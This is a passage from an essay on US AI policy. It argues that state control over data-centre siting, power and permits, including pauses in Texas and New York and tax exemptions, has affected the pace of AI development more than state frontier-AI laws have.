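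But a state can use its control over land and power with less risk of being overruled. The White House framework would let local authorities decide where data centres go, and the main federal bills on frontier AI target rules for models. Voters also notice electricity bills and water shortages more readily than a weak safety framework. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, only one in three Americans approved of the fast pace of data centre construction.

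That support has little to do with catastrophic risk. If developers supplied their own electricity and water and paid their taxes, many opponents would have no reason to object, however dangerous the models were. Texas was already moving towards such an arrangement when it asked data centres to prove that they covered their own costs.

So far, state decisions about power and permits have probably slowed AI slightly more than state frontier laws have. Texas held back some environmental permits for up to eight weeks, and New York's moratorium has lasted nearly five months, while no frontier law appears to have delayed a release. But the evidence only covers construction, and nobody has identified a model that came out later because a state refused a permit or a grid connection.

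The exemptions and new permits have probably sped AI up more than state restrictions have slowed it. Texas stopped issuing permits for eight weeks, but its tax exemption has made equipment cheaper for years, and the state approved several gigawatts of new power almost as soon as the pause ended. A moratorium under Hinojosa that lasted through 2027 and covered on-site power could change that, as could an order against OpenAI in Florida or California.
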